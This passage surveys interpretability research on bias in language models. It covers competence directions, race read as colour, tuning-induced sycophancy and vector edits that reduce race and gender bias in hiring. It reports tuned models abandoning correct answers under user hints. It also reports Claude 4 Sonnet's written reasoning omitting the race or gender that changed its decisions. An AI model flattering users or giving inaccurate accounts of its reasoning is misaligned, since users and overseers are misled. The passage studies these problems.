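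Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured a model's estimate of its user's competence. They found a direction for this estimate by subtracting the average vector for sentences by novices from the average for sentences by experts. Adding the direction to the vectors of Gemma 2 2B raised the share of job applicants the model would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8%. They then asked professional questions with an added remark such as "I'm a woman". They report that users' race and gender changed the competence score but mostly did not affect the reading level of the answers.

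The evidence for race and gender is weak, because the differences were not significant, according to the caption of the paper's main figure. The groups with high scores also differed between the two models: white and Black users in Gemma 2 2B, but low-income, Hispanic and Black users in Gemma 2 9B. Income had a clearer effect, but it also changed the reading level, so a test of behaviour would have found the effect.

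*MIRAGE* (2026) describes what looks like suppression inside the model. It converts the vectors at each layer into word predictions, as if that layer were the last. In three tuned models, a signal linking Muslims with violence rose in the early layers (around layer 8 or 9 of 80 in two of them) and fell almost to zero in the last few. *MIRAGE* attributes the fall to alignment because it began earliest in the model that produced the least violence, but three models are too few to establish that.

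None of the three studies compares its tuned models with their base models, so it is unclear whether tuning left the internal signal unchanged, weakened it or produced it.

### "Black" as a colour

Sun and colleagues compared base and aligned models in *Aligned but Blind*. They wrote 9,232 prompts about stereotypes that link Black people with guilt, weapons and negative traits. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with such a link, and the implicit ones asked it to match "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An unbiased model should agree with the stereotype about 0% of the time on the explicit prompts and choose the stereotypical match about 50% of the time on the implicit ones.

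| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit: stereotyped matches | 64.1% | 91.4% |

If alignment only hid an existing association, the implicit score should have stayed at about 64%. Sun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took its internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts, inserted them into a question asking whether a masked word refers to race or colour, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Their "race-blind" score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race". It was −0.022 in the base model, close to neutral, and 0.188 in the aligned model. The aligned model scored almost the same, 0.189, on prompts explicitly about colours, but −0.345 on prompts that used names typical of Black and white people.

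The aligned model could therefore represent race, but in ambiguous prompts it read the words as colours. Sun and colleagues argue that this keeps its safety training from taking effect. In concealment, the model would instead represent race as before and only withhold the biased answer.

The 91.4% score may not measure prejudice against people. Writers have long used black for bad things and white for good ones, and the aligned model scored 93.6% when the prompt said it was about colour. With names instead of "black" and "white", it scored 38.5%, which is a slight bias in the other direction. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial. The 91.4% shows bias by that definition, but it is weak evidence that the model would treat a Black person worse.

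The aligned 70B model agreed with only 8.1% of the explicit stereotypes, but the aligned 8B model agreed with 61.1%. The internal explanation comes from the 8B model, which did not show the low explicit agreement that the explanation is meant to account for.

The best support for the explanation is a training experiment. Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as races, and stereotyped matches fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. Agreement with explicit stereotypes also fell, to between 0.5% and 15.1% depending on which layers they trained. On the implicit prompts, training only the first 20 layers worked as well as training all 32, while training only the last 12 left 58.7% of matches stereotyped. But some of the training answers discussed discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to be careful about race as well as to notice it.

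### Biases that tuning creates

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, from July 2026, gives the clearest example of tuning adding a bias. It counts how often a model answers a question correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as the user saying the answer is C.

| Model family | Switches, base model | Switches, tuned model |
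|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Qwen is the exception, possibly because its developers used tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining data. OLMo's developers released a version after each stage of training, and most of the change came with the first stage of tuning, which used example answers. The share of correct answers that switched rose from 5.3% to 57.7%.

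A base model might contain the same tendency without acting on it. To check, the team gave the base models the same prompts and trained probes on the base models' vectors to predict which answers the tuned model would switch. Because the probes might just be detecting harder questions, the team also ran them on prompts without the cue. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The probes' directions were also nearly at right angles to those in the tuned models, with average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10.

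According to the study, tuning amplified the signal three- to fivefold. That figure compares the tuned models with random guessing but the base models with the stricter control, so the two are not directly comparable. When both are compared with guessing, the increase depends on the cue. For a user's suggested answer, the average AUROC was 0.70 in the base models and 0.83 in the tuned ones. For five other cues, such as an irrelevant fact, it was 0.54 and 0.73. The signal for a user's suggestion was therefore already fairly strong in the base models, although they seldom followed the suggestion, while the signal for the other cues was close to chance before tuning.

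Subtracting the tuned directions corrected 7% to 20% of the switched answers, compared with less than 5% for random directions. At least 90% of the correct answers that the cue had not changed stayed correct. Most of the errors remained, so these directions are only part of the cause.

Tuning can evidently reshape some representations in a network while preserving others. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tested probes for properties that tuned models usually refuse to discuss, and found that probes trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 and Yi sometimes also work on the tuned versions.

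### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

If a model's internal vectors encode race and gender in a way that affects its decisions, developers could try to remove that information from the vectors. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this on models that decide which job applicants to interview, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used real CVs and changed only the signals of race and gender.

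The models were nearly unbiased when given simple prompts that warned against discrimination. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between races or genders. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial difference rose from 2 to 11 points. In 63 cases where changing the candidate's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its written reasoning never mentioned either.

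The differences always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks removed all language about diversity from the company description. This pattern looks more like an overcorrection than an old prejudice against Black people or women reappearing, and it fits the finding that tuning makes models choose women more often for every kind of job. But the researchers tested no base models, so they can't say where the preference came from.

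Their remedy is a relative of LEACE. At each layer, they took the difference between the average vectors for two groups, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u. They then edited every vector v at every layer:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u, so the edit moves every candidate to the same neutral position. They applied the edit for race and gender together. Deleting the directions instead had left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

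The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The directions came from short artificial scenarios but worked on real CVs. They also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three models and by 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. In settings that were already unbiased, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

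Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and did not test whether a new probe could still find race or gender in the edited vectors. By their formula, even a linear probe probably could. In the earlier LEACE example, the groups have means (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the coordinates have variances of 5 and 2. Dividing the difference between the means by the standard deviations and rescaling to length 1 gives u = (0.53, 0.85). The edit moves the means to (0.26, −0.17) and (−0.26, 0.17), which are closer but still different, so the vectors are not linearly guarded. The decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments still became nearly equal, which is further evidence that a model can stop using information that its vectors still contain.

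Such edits do not always work on new prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who erased racial information from two small models and cut the bias by about half, but the edits worked poorly on prompts in a different format. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), however, reports that training models to unlearn gender stereotypes also made their later decisions fairer.

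Karvonen and Marks could edit only open models, so they did not test the remedy on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, which had shown the same bias. They compared only Black candidates with white candidates and men with women, and their prompts typically had no detailed job description. They did not try to remove general associations, such as the one between nurses and caregiving. They also did not test the edited models on word lists or dialect prompts, where the bias went against Black people instead of in their favour.
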